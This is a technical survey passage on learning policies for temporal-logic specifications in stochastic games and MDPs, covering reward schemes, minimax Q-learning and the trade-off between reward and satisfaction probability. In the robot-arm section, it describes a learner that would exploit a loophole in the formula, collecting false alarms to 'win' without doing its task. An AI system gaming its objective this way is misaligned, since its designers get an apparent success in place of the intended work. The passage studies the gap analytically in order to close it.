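This was tested on a grid with a tempting dead end, a row of accepting states near the start that leads to a sink where the run fails. The better route goes through a gate that lets the agent pass only some of the time. C and D are at most 10 and N is 1, so U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95 suffice. In the experiments, U = 0.1 with γ = 0.99 led to the optimal policy, but raising U to 0.5 or lowering γ to 0.9 did not. More cautious settings, U = 0.01 or γ = 0.995, did no harm.

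C, D and N are unknown when the system is unknown. Shao and Kwiatkowska write that C and D are at most |S|/p, where |S| is the number of states and p is the smallest non-zero transition probability. This bound is too low for some systems. Suppose an agent must win ten fair coin tosses in a row to reach a rejecting sink, each loss sends it back to the start, and the start is accepting. The agent visits the start 1,024 times on average, but |S|/p is 22. A safe value of U can therefore be exponentially small in the number of states. Shao (2025) still writes in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that methods with optimality guarantees are impractical, both because these parameters are hard to choose and because the methods need so much experience.

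### Minimax Q-learning

With rewards and discounts in place, any algorithm that learns worst-case returns will do. Bozkurt and colleagues use minimax Q-learning, which Michael Littman introduced in 1994. The learner keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for each product state s and action a, its current estimate of the worst-case return after taking a in s. When it takes a and sees the next state s′, it updates the entry:

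Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [R(s) + γ(s) × V(s′)]

R(s) and γ(s) are the reward and discount factor of s, and the learning rate α sets how far each update moves the entry. V(s′) is the largest entry Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′ if the controller owns s′, and the smallest if the adversary does.

When the courier takes the short route, the next state belongs to the adversary. The update therefore uses the lower of the estimates for passing and pushing, even if the adversary lets the courier pass this time. This allows the table to converge to worst-case returns even when the adversary plays badly during training, provided that both players keep trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. Bozkurt notes in his thesis that differing discount factors across states do not prevent this convergence, because even the largest is below 1.

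The method is *model-free*, meaning the learner stores the table but no estimate of the transition probabilities. It needs an adversary that explores. In a simulator, the program can choose the adversary's actions, usually the most damaging one according to the table and occasionally a random one. A real opponent might withhold its most damaging move until training ends, and the table would then contain no evidence of it. Even in a simulator, convergence can be arbitrarily slow if the game has very small transition probabilities, and the theorem gives no bound on the number of samples.

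### Adding colours only when needed

The discount factors get closer to 1 with every extra colour. With seven colours and ε = 0.01, colour 0 has a discount factor of 1 − 10⁻¹⁴, so information about distant rewards spreads through the table very slowly. Bozkurt and colleagues reduce this problem with *lazy colour generation*, which makes κ copies of the product game, called levels. At level ℓ, the learner uses the rewards and discounts for an automaton with only ℓ colours and treats any colour above ℓ − 1 as ℓ − 1.

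Play begins at level 1. When it visits a state whose colour c is too large for the current level, it moves with a small probability τ to level c + 1, at which c is the top colour. It never moves back down. If a large colour keeps recurring, then with probability 1 play reaches the level that takes it into account. If a large colour turns up only a few times, play may well stay at a lower level, where rewards are larger. Suppose an automaton has five colours and a good policy relies on colour 1. In the basic scheme with ε = 0.01, each visit to colour 1 gives a reward of 10⁻⁸, compared with 0.01 at level 2.

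The return still tends to the satisfaction probability, provided τ shrinks more slowly than ε, because the referee then rarely ends the run before play reaches the right level. However, the table is κ times as large.

Bozkurt and colleagues also propose a shortcut that needs only three discount factors, however many colours there are. Their earlier Rabin-based method also used three tiers of discounting. In the shortcut, the controller picks an odd colour k, after which states of colour k give reward ε² and have discount factor 1 − ε². States of larger colours have discount factor 1 − ε, and states of smaller colours have 1 − ε³. The controller can later switch, but only to a larger odd colour. As with several Rabin pairs, the adversary can play against the controller's choice, so in the limit the return is only a lower bound on the satisfaction probability.

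### Grid worlds and a robot arm

Bozkurt and colleagues tested all three variants on small grids, where a robot moves one cell at a time and the adversary can make it slip sideways with probability 0.2. The formula was

((FG *workspace* ∧ GF *charger* ∧ GF *region*) ∨ FG *charger*) ∧ G ¬*danger*.

The robot must avoid the danger zone and either settle in the workspace while repeatedly returning to a charger and an assigned region, or settle at a charger. The automaton has 4 states and 5 colours. The learners used ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.1 in episodes of 1,000 steps, and the results are averages over 10 runs. The researchers scored the policies with PRISM, a program that computes the exact worst-case satisfaction probability from the full game's transition probabilities.

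They also compared the variants with Hahn and co-authors' 2020 method, which builds something like the referee into the game by adding terminal states that play enters with a probability that depends on the colour. A reward of 1 with probability 10⁻⁸ has the same expected value as a guaranteed reward of 10⁻⁸, but a learner may go a hundred million steps without receiving the reward of 1.

| Grid | Basic scheme | Lazy colours | Three-colour shortcut | Hahn and co-authors |
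|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle at a charger that traps the robot | Learned well | Almost as well | Almost as well | Poor |
| Settle at a charger inside the workspace | No convergence until 10⁸ steps | Much better than basic | Best | No convergence after 10⁹ steps |
| Alternate between charger and region near the danger zone | Slow | Best | Failed | Failed |

In the grid with the trap, the good policy relies on colour 3, which is near the top of the range, so the basic scheme already gives fairly large rewards and the refinements don't help. Settling at the charger inside the workspace relies on colour 1, for which the basic reward is 10⁻⁸. Under Hahn et al.'s method, the probability of receiving any positive reward there is also 10⁻⁸.

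In the third grid, the adversary can exploit the robot's commitment to either colour. The robot has to be ready to win through colour 3 by patrolling or through colour 1 by staying in one particular cell. If it commits to colour 3, the adversary can force it into that cell, where it needs colour 1, and if it commits to colour 1, the adversary can force it out.

Bozkurt's thesis adds a ten-by-ten grid in which the adversary can shift the danger zone and a pile of garbage. A robot that starts in the far corner has to cross the row where the danger zone moves, so no policy can succeed with probability above 0.9. Lazy colours came close to 0.9, the basic scheme reached about 0.5 without converging, and the other two schemes learned nothing useful. But when the robot started at the charger, the basic scheme learned fastest at first.

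A further test used a simulated robot arm and replaced the table with a neural network. The arm had to keep visiting a green and a blue ball, eventually stay inside the box those two balls span, and never touch a red ball, which the adversary placed at one of five random positions before each episode. The lazy variant found reasonable policies after about 0.7 million steps and near-optimal ones after about 1.4 million. No program can compute exact probabilities here, so the researchers counted a 200-step episode as a success if the arm avoided the red ball and reached each target at least five times in the second half.

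Bozkurt's thesis reports a harder version, with two tasks and an adversary that can move the red ball during the episode. Lazy colours did best on both tasks. On one of them, the basic scheme learned no reasonable policy, while the method of Hahn and co-authors became near-optimal after a million steps. This contradicts the earlier manuscript, which described that method's rewards as too sparse for neural networks. The difference may be due to ε, which Bozkurt raised to 0.25 to make training more stable, since larger values also make rewards more frequent. He could do this because the arm reaches any position quickly. Option A, with 50 steps between deliveries, would have a return of about 0.01 at ε = 0.25. The arm results come from finite episodes against an adversary that Bozkurt designed by hand, so they are weaker evidence about the worst case than PRISM's figures for the grids.

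A learner that maximises the probability of acceptance will also exploit any gap in the formula. Bozkurt discusses a robot whose motors an attacker can tamper with. The controller should win if it completes its task or if a detection system catches the attacker. Suppose the robot moves in an unintended direction with probability 0.1 even without an attack, and the system raises an alarm when this happens more than once in four steps. A false alarm then occurs after 47 steps on average. If every alarm counted as a detection, the controller would win with probability 1 without doing the task. In Bozkurt's formula, an alarm instead starts a period of close inspection, and only an attack during that period counts. He points out that the controller still benefits from going to places where its movements are erratic, because inspections keep the attacker away.

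### Discounting only at acceptance

Option A had a lower return than option B because of discounting over the 49 steps between its deliveries. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin et al., 2023) avoids this in MDPs with *eventual discounting*. Each visit to an accepting state earns a reward of 1, and the learner discounts only at those visits, so the kth visit adds γᵏ⁻¹ to the return no matter when it happens. Option A's return is then 1/(1 − γ) and option B's is 0.9/(1 − γ), so option A correctly ranks higher for every γ.

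The scheme can still rank policies incorrectly when one collects many rewards before it fails. With γ = 0.99, a policy that delivers 100 times and then stops for good returns about 63, while a policy that delivers forever with probability 0.5 and never delivers otherwise returns 50. With γ = 0.999, the returns are about 95 and 500, which ranks the two policies correctly.

Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, derive a bound from the work of Voloshin and colleagues. The satisfaction probability of the return-maximising policy falls short of the best possible by at most

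2 log(1/γ) × O,

where O is the largest expected number of accepting visits that any policy makes in runs that violate the formula. Suppose the adversary always pushes and the courier has only its three constant policies. The short route makes 10 deliveries on average before the crash, so O is 10 and the shortfall is at most about 0.2 for γ = 0.99 and 0.02 for γ = 0.999. If the courier may also randomise, O has no upper limit. A courier that takes the long route almost always and the short route very rarely will crash eventually, but it can make any number of deliveries first. The bound then gives no information.

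Under eventual discounting, a policy that reaches its goal after a million steps also scores as well as one that reaches it after three. Jackermeier and Abate consider efficiency important in practice, so they discount every step and accept that the resulting policy may not have the highest satisfaction probability. They expect the loss to be small in general, but it depends on the task. With γ = 0.99 and every step discounted, option A returns about 1.5 and option B returns 90, so the learner would choose B and its avoidable 10 per cent risk of failure.

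### What a reward cannot capture

Every scheme described so far has a parameter that must be close enough to its limit, and how close depends on the game. Better design cannot remove this dependence as long as the return is discounted. Alur and co-authors proved in 2021 that no translation of LTL into discounted reward preserves the best policies in every MDP if it uses only the formula.

The formula G *safe* shows why. Fix any bounded reward that depends on the labels seen so far, and any discount factor below 1. Let V be the return of a run that is always safe, and W the return of a run that is unsafe at the first step and safe at every later step. A policy that always produces the safe run must rank above one that always produces the unsafe run, so V must be greater than W.

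A careful policy produces the safe run with probability 0.9 and the unsafe run with probability 0.1, so its return is 0.9V + 0.1W. A doomed policy stays safe for T steps and then always has one unsafe step, so its satisfaction probability is 0. As T grows, discounting reduces the effect of the violation on the doomed policy's return, which approaches V. For large enough T, the doomed policy has a higher return than the careful one.

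Average reward avoids this problem because a violation can change the reward of every later step. If the learner receives 1 per step until the first unsafe state and 0 from then on, its expected average equals the probability of satisfying G *safe*. Recurrence formulas are harder. If each delivery earns a reward of 1, option A averages 0.02 per step and option B averages 0.9.

As Shao and Kwiatkowska describe it, Hahn and co-authors reduced LTL in MDPs to average reward in 2019 by adding sink states to the product. If each visit to an accepting state sends the run to a sink with a small probability p, and the sink gives a reward of 1 per step forever while everything else gives 0, the long-run average reward is the probability of ever reaching the sink. Option A reaches it with probability 1 and option B with probability 0.9, for any p. If p = 1 − γ, this average equals 1 − γ times the return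 under eventual discounting, so the two schemes rank policies identically. The policy that delivers 100 times and stops is therefore a problem here too, and p must again be small enough for the given MDP.

### Sparse reward

Even with suitable parameters, a learner may have to complete much of the task by chance before it receives any reward. Because the automaton is fully known, the learner can get more from each step. When a robot moves between cells, the learner can compute how the automaton would have moved from each of its states and update the table for all of them. A robot that enters the workspace before visiting the entrance thereby also learns the value of that step for a robot that has already visited the entrance. Voloshin and colleagues call this *counterfactual experience replay*. Shao and Kwiatkowska use the same idea and point out that it preserves optimality guarantees, because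 every imagined transition has the same probabilities as a real one. The same reasoning should apply to minimax Q-learning, which can also learn from moves that neither player's current policy would make.

Shao and Kwiatkowska add a counter that raises the reward as the run visits more accepting states, so a few early visits on the way to a dead end earn little reward. They tested the counter and counterfactual updates on an eight-by-eight frozen lake, where the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and has to keep returning to one of two camps without falling into a hole. Their versions with counterfactual updates converged after about 150,000 steps, while three earlier methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million. In a larger office task, adding counterfactual updates to the counter cut the time to convergence from 96.8 to 27.5 seconds, even though each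 step took more computation.

Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, change the reward. In one of their examples, a car starts at 10 metres per second, brakes at a constant rate, and has to stop in a parking area without touching the grass. Any braking rate between 2.5 and 5 metres per second squared satisfies the formula and every other rate violates it, so a learner that brakes at 1 metre per second squared gets almost no indication that it should brake harder.

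The remedy is to soften the labels. The car gets a probability of being on the grass, which changes smoothly with its position, rather than a yes-or-no label. The automaton then has a probability for each of its states, and the reward depends on the total probability of the accepting states. Because the reward also changes smoothly with the car's position, a simulator that can differentiate its equations of motion can calculate how each action affects the reward.

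In one test, a cart had to swing a pole through a sequence of positions while keeping its speed within limits. The automaton had three states with 64 transitions each, and only one of these transitions gave a reward. Two algorithms that used the simulator's gradients reached returns above 0.8 within 20 million steps. Two standard algorithms that did not use these gradients ran for 100 million steps, and one still failed in all five runs while the other failed in one. Results were similar for simulated robots with one, two and four legs. When the gradient-based algorithms received the original all-or-nothing rewards, they mostly did worse than the standard ones, so the gain depended on the softened labels.

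None of these tests included an adversary, and they measured return rather than satisfaction probability. The softened return can differ from the original, and Bozkurt, Belta and Lin's bound on the difference is small only if the chance of misreading the labels is far below the reward for an accepting state. The return matches the satisfaction probability only as that reward tends to 0, so the labels must become sharper as it shrinks, which brings back some of the flat stretches that the softening was meant to remove.

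## How much reward a specification costs, and what the best policies look like

Rewarding acceptance trains the learner to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, regardless of any other reward. A courier trained this way might take the long route in every round for a return of 40, although other policies satisfy the formula with the same probability and achieve a return of almost 50. If the other reward also matters, the designer has to decide how much of it to give up for a higher satisfaction probability. That decision affects the form of the policy as well as its return, because the best compromises often need memory or randomisation that neither objective needs alone.

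### Four ways to combine the aims

Let R be a policy's worst-case return and P its worst-case satisfaction probability.

| Formulation | What the controller does | What it assumes about a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Specification first | Makes P as high as possible, then maximises R among the policies that achieve this | No amount of reward makes up for any extra risk |
| Minimum probability | Maximises R subject to P ≥ p | The risk is free up to 1 − p and unacceptable beyond it |
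| Weighted sum | Maximises R + wP | Each percentage point of risk costs w/100 units of reward |
| Reward floor | Maximises P subject to R ≥ r | Avoiding it is worth any reward above r and none below |

Many different programs can satisfy the same formula, so Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009), in *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives*, rank the programs that satisfy it by a reward. Their example is an arbiter, a program that gives clients access to a shared resource. The formula requires it to grant every request eventually and never to serve two clients at once. An arbiter that offers access to each client in turn, whether or not anyone has asked, satisfies the formula. The designer could add clauses to rule this out, but such clauses are easy to forget and often make the specification impossible to satisfy. The reward can instead fall with every unnecessary grant.

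Putting the specification first can greatly reduce reward. The courier can achieve P = 1, so it must never take the short route, even if a push causes a crash only once in a billion trips. In *How hard is it to solve constrained sc-LTL planning problems?*, Xuan and Wang give the example of a surveillance drone operator who may tolerate losing a few drones if the survey goes much faster. A minimum probability of satisfying the specification expresses this tolerance directly. A reward floor suits an operator who has to cover running costs and wants the safest policy that does so.

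A weighted sum needs no hard limit, but the designer has to choose how much weight to give the probability of satisfying the specification, and the right weight depends on the game. The worst case also needs care, because the adversary policy that reduces reward most may not be the one that reduces the probability of satisfaction most. In the courier game, a push reduces both, so a single adversary policy is the worst for every formulation.

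### The courier's frontier

Suppose the courier takes the short route n times and, if it survives, never takes it again. From then on it idles almost always and delivers just often enough to satisfy the formula, which earns close to 50. The adversary pushes on every trip, so P = 0.9ⁿ. Each trip pays 10 and multiplies the value of everything after it by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The return therefore approaches

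R = 10(1 + 0.81 + … + 0.81ⁿ⁻¹) + 0.81ⁿ × 50 = (1000 − 50P²)/19,

since 0.81ⁿ = P². The last column below gives the return of a simpler compromise with the same P. This courier tosses one weighted coin at the start, then either plays safe for ever or takes the short route for ever.

| Short trips | P | R, trips first | R, single coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 50.5 | 50.26 |
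| 2 | 0.81 | 50.91 | 50.5 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 51.71 | 51.08 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 52.31 | 51.71 |
| No limit | 0 | 52.63 | 52.63 |

The coin toss does worse everywhere between the two ends, by up to 0.66. If the toss goes the risky way, the courier still takes the short route in round 50, when discounting has made the extra reward almost worthless but a crash violates the formula as completely as in round 1. The best policy therefore takes all its risks at the beginning. A short trip in the first round adds 0.5 to the return, while the same trip ten rounds later adds only 0.17 for the same 10 per cent risk.

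After n trips, one more adds 0.5 × 0.81ⁿ to the return and lowers the satisfaction probability by 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ. Under a weighted sum, the extra trip is worth taking if w < 5 × 0.9ⁿ. If w exceeds 5, the best policy is to make no trips, which gives P = 1. Differentiating the formula for R at P = 1 gives a threshold of about 5.26, but the courier can only make whole trips. The best number of trips is three at w = 4 and sixteen at w = 1, and the courier should keep making trips forever only if w = 0.

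With w = 4, a courier that survives its three trips is back at the depot, facing the same game as at the start. If it replanned with the same weight, it would take three more trips. A courier that replanned in every round would never stop, and would crash with probability 1. To stop after three trips, the courier has to keep to its original plan, which discounts later reward but gives full weight to satisfying the specification.

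The two constrained formulations can also produce policies whose values fall between the rows of the table. If the courier needs P ≥ 0.95, it takes the short route in the first round with probability 1/2 and earns 50.25. If it needs a return of 51, it takes two short trips and then a third with probability 0.29, which gives P of about 0.79. Maximizing a weighted sum would select such a mixture only when policies tie.

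The courier gives up more reward by insisting on P = 1 when crashes on the short route are rarer. If a push causes a crash with probability c, taking the short route in every round returns 10/(0.1 + 0.9c), while safe play still returns about 50. Insisting on P = 1 therefore loses 2.6 at c = 0.1, 41.7 at c = 0.01, and nearly 50, half of what the courier could have earned, at one crash in a billion trips. A weighted sum selects P = 1 when the weight exceeds 5/c − 45, a threshold that rises from 5 to 455 as c falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Like the crash penalty, the weight cannot be set well without knowing c.

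### Memory and randomisation

Every compromise in the table requires the courier to remember something. A memoryless courier takes the short route with the same probability in every round. If that probability is positive, the courier keeps facing pushes until it crashes, so P = 0. If it is 0, P = 1 when the courier sometimes takes the long route and P = 0 when it always idles, so randomising cannot produce a value in between. The product game does not supply the needed memory, because the automaton for the courier's formula records whether a crash has happened but does not count trips.

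Memory and randomisation can partly replace each other. The following three policies all have P = 0.5.

| Policy | Memory states | R |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin at the start to choose safe play or the short route for ever | 2 | 51.32 |
| Take the short route, and after each trip switch to safe play with probability 1/9 | 2 | 51.79 |
| Take six short trips, then a seventh with probability 0.59 | 8 | 51.97 |

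The repeated coin toss roughly tracks time, using the same number of memory states as the single toss, and recovers about 70 per cent of the gain from an exact count. *The Many Faces of Strategy Complexity* notes that such trade-offs between memory and randomisation can arise in general. Dantam (2026), in *Strategy Complexity and Computational Complexity in Simple Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives*, observes that deterministic memoryless policies are enough for many single aims but usually fail when a player has several.

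Xuan and Wang give a small MDP in which the best policy needs both. The agent starts in one of two places with equal probability. It should reach a goal as often as possible while visiting a checkpoint with probability at least 0.9.

- From the first, each attempt at the checkpoint succeeds with probability 0.1, and the agent can try again as often as it likes. Going to the goal is final.
- From the second, the agent has to choose between the goal and the checkpoint, and either choice is final.

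In the first location, the agent should keep trying until it has visited the checkpoint and then leave for the goal. This achieves both aims but requires the agent to remember whether it has visited the checkpoint. In the second location, it should choose the checkpoint with probability 0.8 and the goal with probability 0.2. It then visits the checkpoint with probability 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and reaches the goal with probability 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Without randomising in the second location, it would have to choose the checkpoint there every time and would reach the goal with probability 0.5.

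This pattern holds for every MDP in which finite histories can establish both aims. Xuan and Wang run one automaton for each aim alongside the MDP, so that the product state shows which aims the agent has achieved. A policy that uses only the product state is then enough. It may need to randomise until it achieves one aim, and it then pursues the other deterministically. A linear program finds the best such policy. The result does not extend to the courier's formula, which no finite history can establish, or to games with an adversary.

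### Near-optimal return with certain satisfaction

If the courier insists on P = 1, it can only idle or take the long route. Suppose it takes the long route with probability q in each round and idles otherwise. For any q above 0 it delivers infinitely often with probability 1. It earns 5 − q per round on average, so its return is

(5 − q)/(1 − 0.9) = 50 − 10q.

With q = 0.001 the return is 49.99. No policy with P = 1 reaches 50, however much memory it has, because each delivery lowers that round's reward by one. At q = 0 the return is exactly 50, but the courier never delivers, so P is 0.

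The whole specification therefore lowers the achievable reward by 52.6 − 50 = 2.6, all because of "never crash". The courier can make the loss from "deliver infinitely often" arbitrarily small.

Wen and Topcu (2015), in *Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Rabin Games with Discounted Reward*, prove a general result of this kind. If the controller can win almost surely from every state of the game, then requiring it to do so does not lower the best return it can approach. The controller follows a reward-maximising policy for C steps and then switches to a winning one. It can still win from wherever it has ended up, and discounting makes the reward it loses after the switch negligible. To come within ε of the best return, it is enough that

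C > log(ε(1 − γ)/R_max)/log γ,

where R_max is the largest reward for a single step. For the courier with ε = 0.01, once the short route is gone, this gives 81 rounds of idling before the switch to the long route. In fact 66 are enough.

A specification can reduce the achievable return only if the game has states from which the controller cannot guarantee satisfying the specification with probability 1. In an example from Wen and Topcu, the controller can move to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, but from there it can never reach the state that the specification requires it to visit infinitely often. The best return is 0 with the specification and γ/(1 − γ) without it, which is 9 when γ = 0.9.

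A courier that idles for 66 rounds and then takes the long route forever has a return of 49.99 measured from the start, but after round 66 it can expect only 40. Wen and Topcu want a policy to be near-optimal from every state, including those that the run reaches much later. They illustrate the difference with a game that starts in a state where the controller earns nothing and has at most a 0.001 probability of leaving at each step. The controller usually stays there for more than 100 steps. If γ = 0.9 and rewards are at most 1, all reward after that point is worth less than 0.0003 when discounted to the start. Almost any winning policy therefore looks near-optimal from the start, even one that earns nothing after leaving the first state.

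The randomising courier avoids this problem because it expects 50 − 10q on every visit to the depot. Wen and Topcu explain in two steps why such policies work:

- A memoryless policy is near-optimal if it takes a reward-maximising action with high enough probability in every state. A wrong action costs at most R_max/(1 − γ), so choosing wrongly with probability δ at each step costs at most about δR_max/(1 − γ)².
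- Whether a memoryless policy wins almost surely depends only on which actions have positive probability, not on how large the probabilities are.

The controller can therefore assign a tiny probability to the actions that secure the formula and the rest to the reward-maximising actions. For a return within 0.1 of the best, the courier could take the long route with probability 0.0002 under Wen and Topcu's bound. The exact calculation gives 0.01, because the courier loses one unit of reward for a delivery, whereas the bound assumes it loses all its future reward.

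The two steps conflict if taking a reward-maximising action infinitely often violates the specification. Wen and Topcu describe a game in which the controller has to visit a state s₀ infinitely often and a state s₁ only finitely often, and the action with the highest reward at s₀ leads to s₁. A memoryless policy that gives this action any positive probability visits s₁ infinitely often, so a memoryless winning policy can never take it. With γ = 0.9, its return from some state is at least 18 below the best. A controller with a counter can take the action many times and then stop. For games in which the controller can win from every state, Wen and Topcu show that memoryless policies can win almost surely and come arbitrarily close to the best return of any winning policy exactly when some memoryless winning policy gives positive probability to a reward-maximising action in every state.

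A Büchi condition always meets this requirement, because the controller may visit any state as long as it keeps returning to accepting states. Wen and Topcu (2016) state the resulting theorem in *Probably Approximately Correct Learning in Stochastic Games with Temporal Logic Specifications*. If the controller can satisfy an LTL formula almost surely, and the formula has a deterministic Büchi automaton, then for every ε > 0 some memoryless policy in the product satisfies the formula almost surely and has a return within ε of the best.

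The earlier arguments help explain why. A controller can use only actions that cannot take play out of the winning states. With these actions, it has a deterministic memoryless winning policy that, whatever the adversary does, has a positive chance of reaching an accepting state within as many steps as the product has states. At each step, the controller follows this policy with probability δ and otherwise maximises reward among the allowed actions. It then has a small but fixed chance of following the winning policy for that many steps in a row and reaching an accepting state. Because play never leaves the winning states, this chance recurs infinitely often, so the controller reaches accepting states infinitely often with probability 1. As δ shrinks, its return approaches the best possible with these actions.

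The theorem covers the courier's formula but not FG *a*, which has no deterministic Büchi automaton. It also doesn't guarantee how often the controller makes progress. For example, the courier with q = 0.001 delivers about once in a thousand rounds. Wen and Topcu's 2016 paper also gives an algorithm that learns such a policy while it plays.

### Long-run average reward

Under mean payoff, short trips never help, and an idle courier earns the best average, which is 5. A courier that delivers once every m rounds satisfies the formula and averages 5 − 1/m. One that delivers only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on never stops delivering, but its deliveries become so rare (20 in the first million rounds) that its average tends to 5. In this game the specification lowers the best discounted return by 2.6 but does not lower the best mean payoff.

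Under discounting, this courier could only approach the best return. It can attain the best average, but only by counting without limit. Bloem and colleagues describe the same need for unlimited memory in an arbiter that should grant requests as rarely as possible. Granting one every k ticks earns 1 − 1/k, so a larger k always earns more, but no arbiter with finite memory earns 1. They prove that in the games they study, which have an adversary but no randomness, for any ε > 0 some finite-memory policy comes within ε of the best value.

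Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, study games of the same kind and show how an optimal policy can work. When the controller plays alone, in round i it visits a state with the colour it needs, then maximises the average for i steps before going back. These visits become rarer, so their effect on the average vanishes. In the full game, the controller also has an optimal policy, though it may need infinite memory, while the adversary always has an optimal policy that needs no memory.

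Requiring the average reward to stay above a fixed level removes the need for infinite memory. *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* (Dantam and Mayr, 2026) considers a controller that must satisfy a parity condition and keep its mean payoff strictly above 0. Subtracting a constant from every reward turns any other threshold into this case. If the controller can meet both requirements with probability 1, the number of memory states it needs in the worst case is as follows.

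| Policy | MDP | Stochastic game |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Exponential in the size of the MDP | At most doubly exponential in the size of the game |
| Randomised | 1, so memoryless | The number of distinct winning colours |

The courier example shows why a deterministic policy can need memory exponential in the number of digits in the reward threshold. A deterministic courier with m memory states cannot idle for m rounds in a row and then deliver, because it would have repeated a memory state and would idle forever. It must therefore deliver at least once every m rounds, so it averages at most 5 − 1/m. To average above 4.999999, it needs more than a million memory states, although the threshold has only seven digits. A randomising courier needs no memory and averages 4.9999999 with q = 0.0000001.

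The same approach works in any MDP. Suppose the run settles in a set of states whose largest colour is odd and which allows a positive average reward. The controller mostly takes the high-reward actions and gives every other action that stays in the set a tiny probability. It then visits every state in the set infinitely often, including those with the largest colour, and takes the other actions too rarely to bring the average down to 0.

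Playing against an adversary can require some memory, as in a game that Dantam and Mayr construct. In each round, the adversary names a number k from 1 to n and takes 2k − 1 from the controller. The controller then names a number j from 1 to n and receives 2j. The colours are set so that the controller violates the parity condition if the largest number it names infinitely often exceeds the largest number the adversary names infinitely often. Copying the adversary, which requires remembering k, earns 1 per round and satisfies the condition. Naming a smaller number loses at least 1, and naming a larger number can violate the condition if it recurs.

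Copying requires n memory states, one for each number the adversary might have named, even if the controller can randomise. If the adversary always names 1, the controller needs a memory state in which it never names anything higher. If the adversary always names 2, staying in that state loses reward, so the controller needs another in which it may name 2 but nothing higher, and so on up to n. Dantam and Mayr prove that no policy with fewer than n memory states can guarantee any positive probability of success.

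The controller for the upper bound alternates between phases. In the first, it mostly maximises reward and occasionally tries for the largest winning colour. When it reaches a state where it cannot force that colour, it can switch to a policy for a smaller game with fewer colours. It may return to the first phase while the total reward is still negative, so it must stay there long enough to make up the loss. It does this without counting, by leaving with a very small probability at each step, much like the courier that switches to safe play after a random number of trips.

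All this requires the mean payoff to be strictly above 0. If it only has to be at least 0, the controller may need infinite memory even when it is the only player and nothing is random. If we subtract 5 from the courier's rewards, idling earns 0 and a delivery by the long route earns −1. Any finite-memory courier that keeps delivering does so with some positive frequency, even if it randomises, so its average is below 0. To average exactly 0, the courier must deliver at ever longer intervals, such as in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A designer can avoid the problem by setting the threshold slightly below the best average.

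Games with more kinds of reward require more memory. Dantam and Mayr build a game with 6k states and 2k kinds of reward, each of which must have a positive average. The adversary makes k two-way choices in each round, and the controller has to repeat them exactly to cancel their effects. The controller therefore needs 2ᵏ memory states even if it randomises, whereas a memoryless randomised policy would be enough in an MDP. They also construct an objective for which both players have optimal memoryless randomised policies in every MDP, but the controller needs infinite memory in a game without chance. So a proof that memoryless policies are enough in MDPs does not always extend to games when the policies are randomised.

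A learner can also put the specification first under average reward. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) does this for absolute liveness specifications, which stay satisfied when any finite sequence of steps is added to the start of a satisfying run. GF *deliver* is one, but the courier's full formula is not, because a crash added at the start would violate it. In the MDPs the paper considers, the best policy satisfies such a specification with probability 0 or 1. In either case, for suitable parameters, the learner's target policy earns an average reward within ε of the best that the specification allows.

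### An adversary that can attack either aim

The order in which the players commit to policies doesn't matter when there is one bounded score, but it can matter when there are separate thresholds for two aims, because the adversary only has to make the controller miss one of them.

Suppose each play divides three points between two aims, and the controller wants the first to average at least two points and the second at least one. The controller goes left or right, possibly at random. Left gives all three points to the first aim. On the right, the adversary decides whether the first aim gets one point or none, and the second aim gets the rest. To meet both thresholds, the controller must go left with probability 1/2 if the adversary gives one point, and 2/3 if it gives none. No single probability works in both cases, so the controller fails if it commits first. The adversary also fails if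 it commits first, even if it randomises, because the controller can then choose a probability that meets both thresholds, so the game is not *determined*.

Brenguier and Forejt (2016), in *Decidability Results for Multi-objective Stochastic Games*, ask which pairs of thresholds a controller can guarantee. One threshold can be a minimum probability and the other a minimum reward, if a reward can represent the probability. In one example, the controller heats one of two rooms in a house at a time while the adversary opens and closes a door, and the thresholds are for energy use and comfort. An earlier algorithm approximates the set of achievable pairs by solving longer and longer finite games, but it cannot decide whether a given pair is in the set, and its description of the set can keep growing.

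Brenguier and Forejt show that for two total rewards in a game that is certain to end, the set has finitely many corners, so a program can decide the question. Their result also covers two discounted rewards with the same discount factor, because discounting by γ is equivalent to ending the game with probability 1 − γ at each step. It doesn't cover the courier's problem, where the pay is discounted but the satisfaction probability is not. The frontier in that problem has infinitely many corners, one for every number of short trips. If the controller has to be deterministic, the general problem for several total rewards is undecidable.

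Requirements that only have to hold with probability 1, or with some probability above 0, are easier to combine. Graf (2026), in *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, considers requirements to reach some states and avoid others. If the controller has to meet several of these at once, the game is determined, and finding the winner is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If the requirements can be combined arbitrarily with "and", "or" and "not", the games are no longer determined, and the problem becomes NEXPTIME-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked in exponential time.

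Ranking the aims also restores determinacy when each aim is either to reach certain states or to avoid them. Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives*, study a controller that maximises the probability of its most important aim, then chooses among the policies that do so to maximise the probability of the next, and so on. In these games, it makes no difference who commits first, and the controller has an optimal deterministic policy.

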